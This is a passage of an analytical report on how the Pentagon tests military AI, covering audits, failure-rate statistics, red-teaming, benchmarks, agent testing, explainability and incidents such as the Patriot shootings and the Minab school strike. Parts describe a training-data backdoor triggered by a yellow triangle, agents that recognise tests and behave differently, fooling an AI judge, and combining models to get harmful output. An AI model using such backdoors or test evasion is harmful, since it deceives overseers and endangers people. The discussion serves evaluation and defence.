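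The auditors' evidence about schedules is indirect. In 2019 the Pentagon's major programmes expected to take about ten years on average to deliver a first usable version. The department rewrote its buying rules in January 2020 to emphasise speed, but by 2025 the average had risen to about 12 years. However, the two averages cover different sets of programmes, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of testing from the many other causes of delay.

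The auditors also did not compare programmes that tested early with similar ones that did not, which would be the most useful evidence for settling the dispute. They compared written policies with the companies' practices, visited three test organisations, and read the documents of eight weapons programmes. The companies chosen as models for the Pentagon were all successful, so a firm that tested early and still went bankrupt would have been left out. The argument for early testing is therefore strong but has only a little evidence to support it. The evidence for the opposite view is weaker, since the Pentagon has not shown how much time its tests take.

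The review's findings on the policies are firmer, because anyone can check what a rule contains. The rules for buying software and for urgent needs included some of the companies' practices. The rules for major weapons and for the middle tier, which together account for most of the spending, largely left them out, and so did the key documents of the eight programmes. The department accepted seven recommendations in full and five in part. It refused one, because the Navy didn't want to write continuing user feedback into its test policy. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the Navy replied that its policy already calls for programmes to work with fleet operators when they define a test's tasks and conditions. That covers the start of testing, but the auditors wanted users involved throughout.

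The software route matters most for AI, and better rules on paper may not be enough there. A scenario study of that route, published in June 2026, found that guidance on testing AI exists but that the Pentagon has integrated it poorly into the route's core rules. A scenario study can expose this gap but can't show how many real programmes it affects. The gap still matters because Pentagon guidance on testing is generally optional, whereas policy is binding, so a manager with a delivery date will read the policy first.

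### Money, people or authority

None of these reviews measured spending on tests, so they can't rule out a shortage of money inside the programmes. The 2022 plan makes a shortage likely because it requires the components to find their own resources and staff for Responsible AI work. Like the manager who pays for the drone's tests out of the drone's own budget, each component has to take the money from something else it wants.

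Lack of money can hardly be the obstacle at the central level. Filling the Responsible AI Division's seven vacancies at $250,000 each would cost $1.75 million a year, or about 0.12% of the Pentagon's FY2027 request for the CDAO's AI development line. Writing a charter for the council would take someone a few days.

The shortage of people is well documented, but it still needs explaining. AI specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, and the Pentagon was shedding civilian staff throughout 2025. Those reasons might explain two or three empty posts, but they don't explain as well why seven out of ten are empty three years after the department approved them, or why officials say they don't expect to fill them.

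The division's limited authority explains more. It can publish a toolkit, but the components decide how to carry out the work, and the tenets behind it draw their authority from a memo. The CDAO has also moved down a level, as its head reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025 and now reports to an under secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) records that the stated purpose of the change was to drive AI adoption. A few months earlier, according to Military Times, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, had complained that the department suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

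Nine of the ten Pentagon components had set up oversight bodies or begun to, but six of the ten said that sharing tools and good practices would help them apply the tenets, and four had run into trouble while the council wasn't meeting. These findings weaken an argument the Pentagon could make, that it needs no strong central office because people close to a weapon know it better than three officials in Washington do.

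Formal authority isn't sufficient either. DOT&E has its powers from Congress, and it still lost most of its staff in a week. An office also needs enough people to know which tests to require, and the Pentagon's leaders control staffing even where the law grants the authority. Recommendations from auditors don't change that, so GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out two earlier recommendations that were still open: defining who is responsible for what when its organisations work together on AI, and assigning someone to identify its AI workforce by a set date.

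## What testing, red-teaming and explainability research can deliver

Even if the Pentagon filled every vacant post and gave its testers real authority, the testers would still lack good ways to check some kinds of AI. More money buys more safety almost directly for some safeguards, but nobody yet knows how to do the work for others, so extra funding there can only pay for research that may fail. These limits come from the technology, so they apply to any armed force, though most of the published research is American.

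### Why AI is harder to test than earlier weapons

Engineers who test a missile can use physics to predict how it will perform in conditions they haven't tested. If it flies well at -20°C and at 40°C, it will almost certainly fly well at 10°C, because its motor and fins respond smoothly to temperature. A few dozen well-chosen shots can therefore represent thousands of others. Software testers also use a few cases to represent many. They sort inputs into classes that should produce the same behaviour, test one or two from each class, and concentrate on the boundaries.

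This works badly for the recognition program in the Army's drone. Training adjusted the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers matched the labels on a set of pictures. Its behaviour therefore depends on what those pictures happened to contain, not on a written rule for what a tank looks like. The program can give different answers for two photographs that look alike to a person, so a correct answer on one is weak evidence that it will get the other right. For the same reason, its error rate can change in unfamiliar terrain.

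There are too many possible conditions to test them all. Suppose the Army cares about 20 kinds of vehicle, 36 viewing angles, 12 distances, 10 levels of light, 10 kinds of weather, 10 backgrounds and 5 kinds of camouflage. That makes 43.2 million combinations, and a team flying 50 trials a day would need more than 2,300 years to try each one once. Testers can instead cover every pair of conditions, such as snow with a side view, at least once, which takes at least 720 trials. But this method relies on failures coming from one or two conditions at a time, so it can miss a failure that occurs only when snow, dusk and a half-hidden turret are combined.

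Earlier test results may no longer hold after the maker updates a system. When a factory changes a bolt on a missile, engineers can usually work out which test results the change might affect. But retraining a recognition program can change all its internal numbers at once, so a version that is better at recognising tractors may be worse at something nobody thought to recheck.

### What a clean test record proves

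Suppose the drone has a fixed probability *p* of marking a civilian vehicle as a tank in each trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in the next. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Testers often want 95% confidence, so they look for the largest failure rate *p* that would still produce *n* clean trials in a row 5% of the time. They find it by solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* is about 3 and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the Army can say that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the Army needs about 30,000 clean trials.

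Engineers of safety-critical equipment set targets this strict. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces a scale of "safety integrity levels", which grades a system by how often it may fail when needed. The table adds the number of trials needed to reach each level, assuming a field trial costs $2,000 and a team can run 50 a day.

| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed | Cost | Time |
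|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | $60,000 | 1 day |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | $600,000 | 6 days |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $6 million | 60 days |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $60 million | 600 days |

On these invented costs, taking one drone program to level 4 would use more than half of the Pentagon's FY2027 request for DOT&E. If the maker updated the program every month and the Army repeated the tests each time, testing would cost $720 million a year, and the team would have to fly 1,000 trials a day to finish before the next version arrived. At 50 trials a day, it could complete 1,500 per version, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 500. Over 100,000 uses, a rate of 1 in 500 would mean 200 misidentified vehicles, compared with 10 at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

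The real cost would probably be higher, because even a very good drone can easily fail at least once during the trials. A program that fails on average once in 20,000 uses has half the failure rate that level 4 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

At a cent per scene, simulating 30,000 scenes costs $300. But the resulting bound applies only to simulated conditions, so the Army still has to fly enough real trials to find out how closely the simulation matches real conditions, such as a wet field at dusk.

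Counting video frames as separate trials also overstates the strength of the evidence. If a drone films 30 flights and testers take 1,000 frames from each, they have 30,000 pictures, but frames from one flight share the same light and mud. With even a modest correlation of 0.1 between frames from the same flight, a standard correction reduces those 30,000 pictures to the equivalent of about 300 independent ones. The testers would have shown a rate below roughly 1 in 100, a bound a hundred times weaker than if all the frames were independent.

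The bound also covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose all the trials took place on dry ground, and the program fails 5% of the time in snow. In a winter campaign where half the flights are in snow, the drone would fail at least 2.5% of the time, 250 times the rate that the trials seemed to rule out.

One better way for armed forces to save money is to run the old and new versions of a program on the same stored pictures and have people check only the cases where the answers differ. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers who want to work on military AI, lists this "diff testing" among the methods worth developing. If 300 answers out of 30,000 change, checking them takes a day or two. This makes monthly updates much less worrying, though it doesn't reveal faults that both versions share.

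Having a soldier check the program's output can help even more. If the program marks the wrong vehicle once in 100 uses and the soldier overlooks one such mistake in 100, the two together fail once in 10,000 uses. The Army can then test each part with hundreds of trials instead of testing the whole system with tens of thousands. This calculation assumes that the soldier's errors are independent of the program's. If the soldier stops paying attention and approves half of the program's mistakes, the combined failure rate rises to 1 in 200.

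Monitoring can also supply trials. A fleet flown unarmed for some months would produce tens of thousands of real uses in real weather, and an error would do much less harm than a mistaken strike. Someone still has to find out what each marked vehicle really was. This is slow, but funding can pay for it, as it can for most of what a narrow, seldom-updated program needs.

### Whether commercial red-teaming meets defence standards

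The large commercial models that the Pentagon now buys have no single task like finding tanks, and their makers check them mostly through red-teaming and general benchmarks. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that this falls short of what defence engineers call verification and validation. Verification shows that a system meets its safety specification, and validation shows that it does its job in its working environment without unacceptable risk.

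Khlaaf and Myers West start with the question of who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists should measure risks and that a democratic society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Once a society has chosen a threshold, engineers gather evidence that a particular system stays below it in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have taken over both jobs, by choosing their own thresholds and then redefining terms such as "safety case" so that weaker evidence appears to meet a defence standard.

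In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies' red teams mostly provoke a model into harmful answers, which the developers then train it to avoid. Khlaaf and Myers West object that no stated use or requirement guides this work, so it can't show that the model is safe for any particular use. They contrast it with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against set requirements and have no general test for "vehicles". A model's score on puzzles is similarly poor evidence of how it will handle intelligence reports.

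If a red team sends a chatbot 10,000 hostile prompts and gets 12 dangerous answers, the 0.12% failure rate doesn't apply to intelligence analysts, who would never write those prompts. The 12 answers are useful to the developers, but a commander can learn very little from them about the chatbot's reliability.

The argument is weaker on what armed forces should do now. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that society may take years or decades to agree on thresholds, but they also reject human performance as a yardstick in the meantime, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This unpredictability is a good reason to look beyond average error rates. If one flaw affects all 10,000 drones, they may all fail at once, which soldiers seldom do. But suppose soldiers at dusk misidentify one vehicle in 50 and the drone one in 500. Rejecting the drone solely because it falls far short of level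 4 would leave more civilians in danger, so a sensible overseer would compare it with both level 4 and human performance.

Defenders of red-teaming mostly answer by asking for more kinds of checking alongside it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, agree that the industry's version is too narrow and call red-teaming a small part of a fuller set of tools. They trace it to Prussian army war games, where officers used it to question a whole plan. They want red teams to examine the complete system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and to include lawyers and subject specialists as well as programmers. For the drone, such a team might ask at the outset what would happen if the enemy parked its tanks beside a clinic, a question that provoking the finished program would not raise.

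Red-teaming can also improve ordinary tests. Suppose a red team finds that a painted pattern makes the drone miss a tank in 8 tries out of 10. The testers can add painted tanks to their plan and measure how often the pattern works at different distances. Without the red team, they might have flown 30,000 trials against only unpainted tanks. Majumdar and colleagues also insist that someone track each finding, fix it and check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. This follow-up probably needs funding more than the red-teaming does, since a clever team can find faults faster than a small programme office can repair them.

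### Benchmarks and a shared testing system

Continuous benchmarking is another reply to the 2025 critique. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so buyers can compare models and repeat the comparison after every update. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes military benchmarks that vendors would have to take before winning a contract and again after delivery. The Pentagon would keep the results in one place, and its staff would attack the models as part of the process. The tasks would include correctly identifying objects in satellite images and following the rules of engagement. This answers much of the critique because the government would choose the tasks with a use in mind.

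The memo would add $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, but it also says that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions. If each evaluation cost $2 million, the combined budget would pay for ten a year across all the models the Pentagon uses. The proposal is therefore affordable but too small for the job it describes. It would also assign the red-team attacks to a cell inside the CDAO, an office that promotes AI adoption, so the cell would need some outside check.

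On 11 March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness" under the name MYSTIC DEPOT and gave them 13 days to respond, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). A harness is software that gives a model tasks, scores its answers and reports the results. Officials wanted one that could test any vendor's AI against government criteria, on ordinary networks, classified clouds and computers with no outside connection. It would also imitate a failing network, launch automated attacks and resist "gaming", in which vendors tune a model to the test.

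The request also included a requirement, quoted by the defence journalist Michael Peck, to find out whether people and AI working together "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Evaluators would have to run the same task with people alone, AI alone and a mixed team. A model that scores 95% alone could still make a team perform worse if analysts stop reading the reports it summarises.

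A good harness would make updates cheaper to test. Building it and writing the tasks is expensive, but running it again next month costs little beyond computing and some expert review. That makes it the best answer so far to monthly versions, at least for software that handles text and stored images. However, the request was only a wish list, and some items on it are unsolved research problems. DARPA warns that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in the real world, and that capable agents can learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it. In January the Defense Intelligence Agency (2026) had also asked industry for ideas on how to test AI. Such requests suggest that agencies do not yet have satisfactory methods.

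### AI agents in command posts

Testing gets much harder when the AI is an agent, which chooses its own sources and uses other software as it works towards a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system of agents that would scan intelligence and operational data and offer commanders options, and promised to test it rigorously. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether rigorous testing of such systems is possible. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified the assumptions about the system being tested that each practice depends on.

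They found eight assumptions, and agents weaken all of them:

- testers can mark out the range of possible behaviour in advance;
- they can specify what information the system will receive;
- the set of tools and databases connected to it stays fixed;
- repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process;
- old test results stay valid until somebody formally changes the system;
- the system's objective stays the same;
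- tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole;
- a human supervisor understands the system and has time to intervene.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent. An agent that remembers earlier sessions may carry a mistaken belief from one trial into the next, so 30,000 runs could provide far less information than 30,000 independent trials. Testers could wipe the agent's memory before each run, but they would then be testing a version that no command post will use.

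Long chains of steps require more testing even if every assumption holds. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and any error spoils the result. For the whole chain to fail less than once in 10,000 runs, each step may fail only about once in 500,000, and demonstrating that for a single step would take 1.5 million error-free trials. Testing complete runs would take only 30,000, but someone has to judge each run, and the final answer may look fine even when one of the steps was dangerous. Testers can have another AI judge the runs, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

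One of their invented scenarios shows why sorting inputs into classes fails. An agent proposes to move two units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas. The other screens the main attack and would leave an hour before it begins. A conventional test plan might put both moves in the class "reassign a unit" and sample only the harmless one.

Agents that are safe alone may also be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got harmful results 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved deliberate misuse, so the figure doesn't carry over to a command post, but it shows that certifying each agent separately doesn't establish that the combined system is safe.

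Richard and colleagues think evidence from testing can support narrow claims about agents if the methods mature. An army could claim, for instance, that an agent is fit for one advisory role under stated conditions, or that its plans vary by no more than a measured amount between runs. It could also put separate software between the agent and its tools to block any order to move a screening unit unless a commander has approved it. Engineers can check a rule that simple by ordinary means, even if they can't predict what the agent will do. The broader claim that an agent will behave acceptably across a campaign has no such support, and some of the evidence for it would have to come from watching the agent in service.

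This work is careful but relies mostly on reasoning. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments on agents, and they chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Classified programmes may also use better methods than the public documents describe. Still, several of the difficulties follow from what an agent is, so classified programmes would face them too. Doubling the test budget for a command-post agent today would pay for more test runs, but it would still be uncertain what the results mean.

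### What explanations are worth to users

If testing can't make an agent predictable, it would help if its users could see when it was going wrong. DARPA tried to make this possible with its large explainable AI (XAI) programme, which it planned from 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021. It wanted users to be able to understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them.

Eleven teams built explanation methods, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. Some teams built programs that were easier to understand from the start. Others made complex networks produce explanations along with their answers, or fitted simpler programs that approximated those networks. About 12,700 people took part in the user studies.

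The DARPA programme's results were useful but modest. DARPA had assumed that the most accurate programs would be the hardest to explain, but the teams found some cases where training a program to explain itself also made it more accurate. Researchers at Berkeley found that users trusted a system more if they could also give it advice. But the psychology team could not turn theories of explanation into a working computer model, and the programme's managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user. They had planned to test the teams on common problems but chose variety instead, which makes it hard to say which method was best. About 10,800 of the participants were unsupervised, many of them presumably at home, so their judgements are weak evidence of how a soldier with a few seconds to decide would judge.

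More trust is not always better. In a later experiment with 340 people, explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when the task was hard and checking the explanation was easier than doing the task alone. For the drone, this suggests a coloured overlay would add little when the tank is in the open, but might help when the tank is a faint shape under a net and the overlay points to a visible gun barrel.

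The evidence since then remains mixed. Explanations that contrast an answer with its alternative, such as why a vehicle is a tank and not a tractor, have improved decisions in some tasks, but in other tasks they have failed to adjust people's trust. Richard and colleagues, reviewing research on supervision, report that showing operators more of a system's workings tends to improve their performance and awareness but can also add to their mental load. Explanations alone are often not enough, and some increase over-reliance by making an answer seem more plausible. The Federation of American Scientists describes under-reliance in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, where expert pilots often took over too early from an AI flying a combat aircraft because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

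DARPA's current researchers acknowledge that many existing methods show only that some feature of the input mattered, not which internal process caused the decision or how that process would behave under stress. The methods also do not scale, because experts have to tailor much of the analysis by hand. If engineers automate the explanations, they risk producing what DARPA calls "fluent but unfaithful narratives", which sound right but do not describe what the program did, and would leave a soldier worse off than having no explanation.

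For soldiers, the main limit is method. But a little money could settle whether a given explanation helps the people who would use it, which the research has mostly left open. Suppose soldiers catch 70% of the drone's mistakes without an overlay. To test whether the overlay raises that to 80%, the Army would need to show them about 300 mistakes with the overlay and 300 without, mixed in with correct answers. A hundred soldiers could do this in an afternoon, though the Army should recruit somewhat more because one person's judgements resemble each other. It should also count how many correct answers they reject. Asking whether they liked the overlay is not enough, since people can be satisfied with an explanation that taught them nothing.

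Explanations may be more useful to engineers and auditors, who have time to study them. Even explanations that are only sometimes right give engineers hypotheses to test.

### Research on attacks against AI

Ordinary statistical estimates of a failure rate assume that nobody is trying to cause failures, which is not true in war. Suppose someone has slipped doctored pictures into the drone's training data, so that the program fails to recognise any tank with a small yellow triangle on its turret. The Army could fly 30,000 successful trials without encountering a yellow triangle. On the first day of fighting, every enemy tank would have one, and the failure rate would rise from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

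Researchers call this a backdoor. DARPA's guide warns that a very small number of manipulated files can create one, and that nobody can realistically guarantee the integrity of training data gathered from the whole internet. It therefore calls for methods that limit how much any suspect batch of data can influence a model, and for tests that detect a backdoor's effects even if nobody finds the manipulated files. It also calls for defences against enemies who use AI to probe a system thousands of times a second and learn from each reply.

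Some of this research covers complete weapons. DARPA has asked for tools to assess military systems as they operate, including a red-teaming toolkit that works by itself. It wanted the tools to cover attackers with different levels of access, from those who know a model's internals to those who can only watch what it does, as well as weaknesses in how a system is built and delivered. For the Army's drone, that would mean checking who can alter the training pictures or the update file, either of which may be easier to attack than the camera.

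DARPA's guide also makes the debatable claim that the benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, so researchers must solve the security problems. A drone that learned the enemy's new camouflage overnight would be valuable, but the enemy could feed it misleading sights, and each day's learning would produce a version that nobody had tested. Until researchers solve these problems, an armed force could collect the new pictures, retrain the program at home and check it before sending it back, though this would cause some delay.

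The research funding looks small relative to its aims. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of up to a year that cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with "several" awards a year across explanation, control and defence against attacks. Ten projects at $3 million would cost $30 million, about 2% of what the Pentagon requested for the CDAO's AI development line in FY2027. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses, with only one accepted from each university. Responding takes little effort and universities want grants, so the number of responses doesn't prove that there are 130 good projects, but it suggests that a lack of willing researchers isn't why DARPA plans so few awards.

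According to DARPA's guide, the problems are "underfunded and under-explored" because they offer companies no quick profit. This explanation is believable, since a company can sell a more capable model to millions of customers, while a defence against enemy camouflage has perhaps a few dozen buyers. DARPA does, however, have an interest in describing its own field as underfunded.

### Where money or method is the tighter limit

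For each safeguard, the useful comparison is between what the next few million dollars could buy and what no amount could buy yet.

| Safeguard | Tighter limit | Best use of more money now |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a narrow program that rarely changes | Money | Field trials in more varied conditions |
| Testing narrow software with monthly updates | Money first, then method | A shared harness and stored test cases |
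| Testing agents in command posts | Method | Research, and software that blocks forbidden actions |
| Red-teaming | Money for skilled people | Staff to follow up and fix what the teams find |
| Monitoring a narrow system | Money | People to check what each output got right |
| Explanations for soldiers | Method | Trials with soldiers that measure their decisions |
| Defence against attacks | Method | More research projects, and control over training data and updates |

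The safeguards that lack methods need research, which costs only millions. Field trials cost more, but they are for systems that people already know how to test. An armed force could pay for both with a small part of its AI budget.

If the Army wants an agent in its command posts next year and the methods for testing it are five years away, a larger test budget will mostly produce reports that satisfy the rules without showing how the agent will behave. Limiting the agent to tasks for which evidence exists would do more for safety, though the Army would lose some of the speed it hoped to gain.

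## What trials and combat use have shown

Some of the faults that worry testers have already killed people or wrecked machines. In a few cases, the records are detailed enough to show whether anyone could have found the fault before it caused harm. The best-documented case is more than twenty years old.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system made up of a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar detects, and missiles. Its job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel of Pentagon advisers, counts eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

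But Patriots also shot down two friendly jets. On 22 March a missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriots brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). According to Fox News, a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar. Neither government's published summary gives the cost of the lost aircraft.

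The Patriot's computer followed criteria that people had written, so it was not AI in today's sense. But CNAS, a Washington think tank, says armed forces should learn from the shootings when they adopt autonomous systems, because a crew had to decide within moments whether to trust a machine.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), explains how the first shooting happened. The Patriot recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight path and their failure to answer an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. Its IFF did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that the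 cockpit instruments did not show.

The Patriot system displayed a jet as a missile coming straight at the crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to engage early and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats more than on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. They fired, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

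In a modest test, engineers could have run ordinary landing approaches through a simulator and counted how many the computer labelled as missiles. That count could have shown how broad the computer's criteria for identifying missiles were. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check after take-off, which might have revealed that the Tornado's transponder was not transmitting.

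More testing would have done less for the other IFF problem, because the fault was already known and the money was needed to fix it. The American panel found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in the war and that many training exercises had already shown this. The panel was "puzzled" that the fault had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon had invested $3 billion in the Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, but telling friend from foe "clearly was not a priority", according to one person quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

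Friendly flights also far outnumbered missiles in the war, so even a low error rate could have made most alarms false. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had recognised every real missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and 9 true ones. A crew trained to trust the system would have been wrong to trust 82% of its alarms. The same computer would have looked almost perfect in a test with equal numbers of missiles and jets.

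Some of the causes remain uncertain. The British inquiry concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's loss, but it listed the other factors only as contributory. The American panel often lacked the data to establish exact causes, and its full report is secret.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 used targeting software on a far larger scale. The Pentagon's public figures for the Maven Smart System measure volume and speed. Besides the 13,000 targets and the cut in targeting times from days to seconds, Stanley told Congress that synchronising targeting across the Middle East command now took hours instead of weeks. The seconds and the hours presumably refer to different steps, but Stanley's statement defines neither step and gives no figures for errors or civilian deaths.

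Hudson writes in an opinion piece that there were 13,500 strikes in total and that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that a model proposed the target, or only that a planner opened a map in the same program. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes Maven's exact role as unclear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

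On 28 February, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. It killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault. The Washington Post (2026) attributes the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Officers had taken the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report relayed by Futurism.

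The United States had earlier classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that nobody saw the note and the military's systems did not share the information.

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites anonymous officials who blame people working from old information. Their account fits the satellite images, which showed new walls and a separate entrance, though the officials may want to protect a programme they value. When the New York Times reported the preliminary finding, investigators were still asking whether an AI model or other data program had contributed, and Hudson notes that the Pentagon had released no final public conclusion. Maven may have played no part, shown the old record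 to people who had no reason to doubt it, or even recommended the target.

Even if human error was to blame, the software could have contributed, because a program that turns an old record into a strike plan within minutes gives people fewer chances to question the record. But the school was hit on the first day of the campaign, and a fixed site could have been on a target list for years, so wartime haste is a weak explanation unless the inquiry shows that planners added the site at the last moment.

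Comparing new satellite images with old ones was the check most likely to have saved the school. If that takes an analyst two hours per site, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000 fixed targets in one week. At $250,000 per analyst a year, this would cost about $260,000. Recognition software could do some of the comparing, so AI might have prevented this error whether or not it contributed to it. Testing Maven's models more thoroughly might not have helped, because even a model that works correctly gives outdated results if its records are out of date.

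Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection centre by about 90% before the war, and that the Middle East command's civilian-casualty team had shrunk from ten people to one. These figures come from one minor outlet and need better support. If they are right, the cuts fell on the people who might have asked for a second look, though it is unclear whether they would have checked this building.

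Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May that the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what the Pentagon learned in Iran, according to The Cipher Brief. His examples were possible uses of autonomy, such as finding mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Outsiders can't tell whether the Iran campaign also offers reasons for caution, because no figures on Maven's errors have been published.

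### Boats and drones that failed in trials

Failures in American trials of uncrewed systems have done much less harm. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials worked on the software, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain overboard. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. It cites one anonymous source who blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software.

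The Pentagon then paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, though nobody has confirmed that its product caused either accident. A cheaper laboratory trial might have found this sort of fault. Engineers could have connected the two suppliers' software, cut the link between them and watched what the engine controls did. The public record doesn't show whether they had tried this.

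In a Navy exercise in May 2025, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped automatically because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Jon Keegan of Sherwood News, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that the idle boats became a hazard to other vessels. Stopping may still have been the right design, since it is safer than letting a boat ignore orders at full speed.

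Two of Anduril's Altius drones also failed in Air Force tests in Florida that November. One fell 8,000 feet to the ground and the other spiralled down, according to a test summary described in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

The YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a statement by the jet's maker, General Atomics, attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Simulated take-offs with different loads might have caught this, but the statement does not explain where the error came from. Flights resumed after six weeks with new software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot" that other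 firms are developing for the jet, so the crash is evidence about ordinary flight software, not AI.

The makers reply that trials exist to find faults. Chomsky writes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril admits it fails "a lot" but says more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year. The company says it found and fixed the boats' software fault before testing resumed. The Air Force also defends taking risks in testing to avoid them in operations.

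This is a good reply, and people who want more money for testing especially should accept it. A crash on a test range often means that the safeguard worked. If an armed force punished every such crash, its engineers would soon design trials that no system could fail.

Anduril's experience in Ukraine shows what can happen when trials don't reveal a fault. Its early Ghost drones struggled against Russian jamming, and one person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and jamming could disrupt flights. A trial against realistic jamming might have revealed this before soldiers depended on the drones. Anduril says that everyone had trouble with jamming at the start of the war, which is probably true. It also says that it redesigned the drone afterwards, but the new version, the Ghost X, reached the front only in December 2023.

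Trials also protect troops only if the results affect what an armed force buys. In the month of the crashes, the Pentagon announced a further Altius purchase worth up to $50 million, on the same day as an Air Force demonstration. Officials may have had good reasons, since the contract includes testing and Anduril cites more than 2,000 flight hours. But Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed, and without that number the flight hours are little evidence of reliability.

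In July 2026, a U.S. Navy crew drove an armed version of one of the boat types from the 2025 collision into a decommissioned warship and blew a hole in its side, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). The warhead worked, but hitting a stationary ship is a different task from avoiding a friendly boat.

### Tests that reached the real internet

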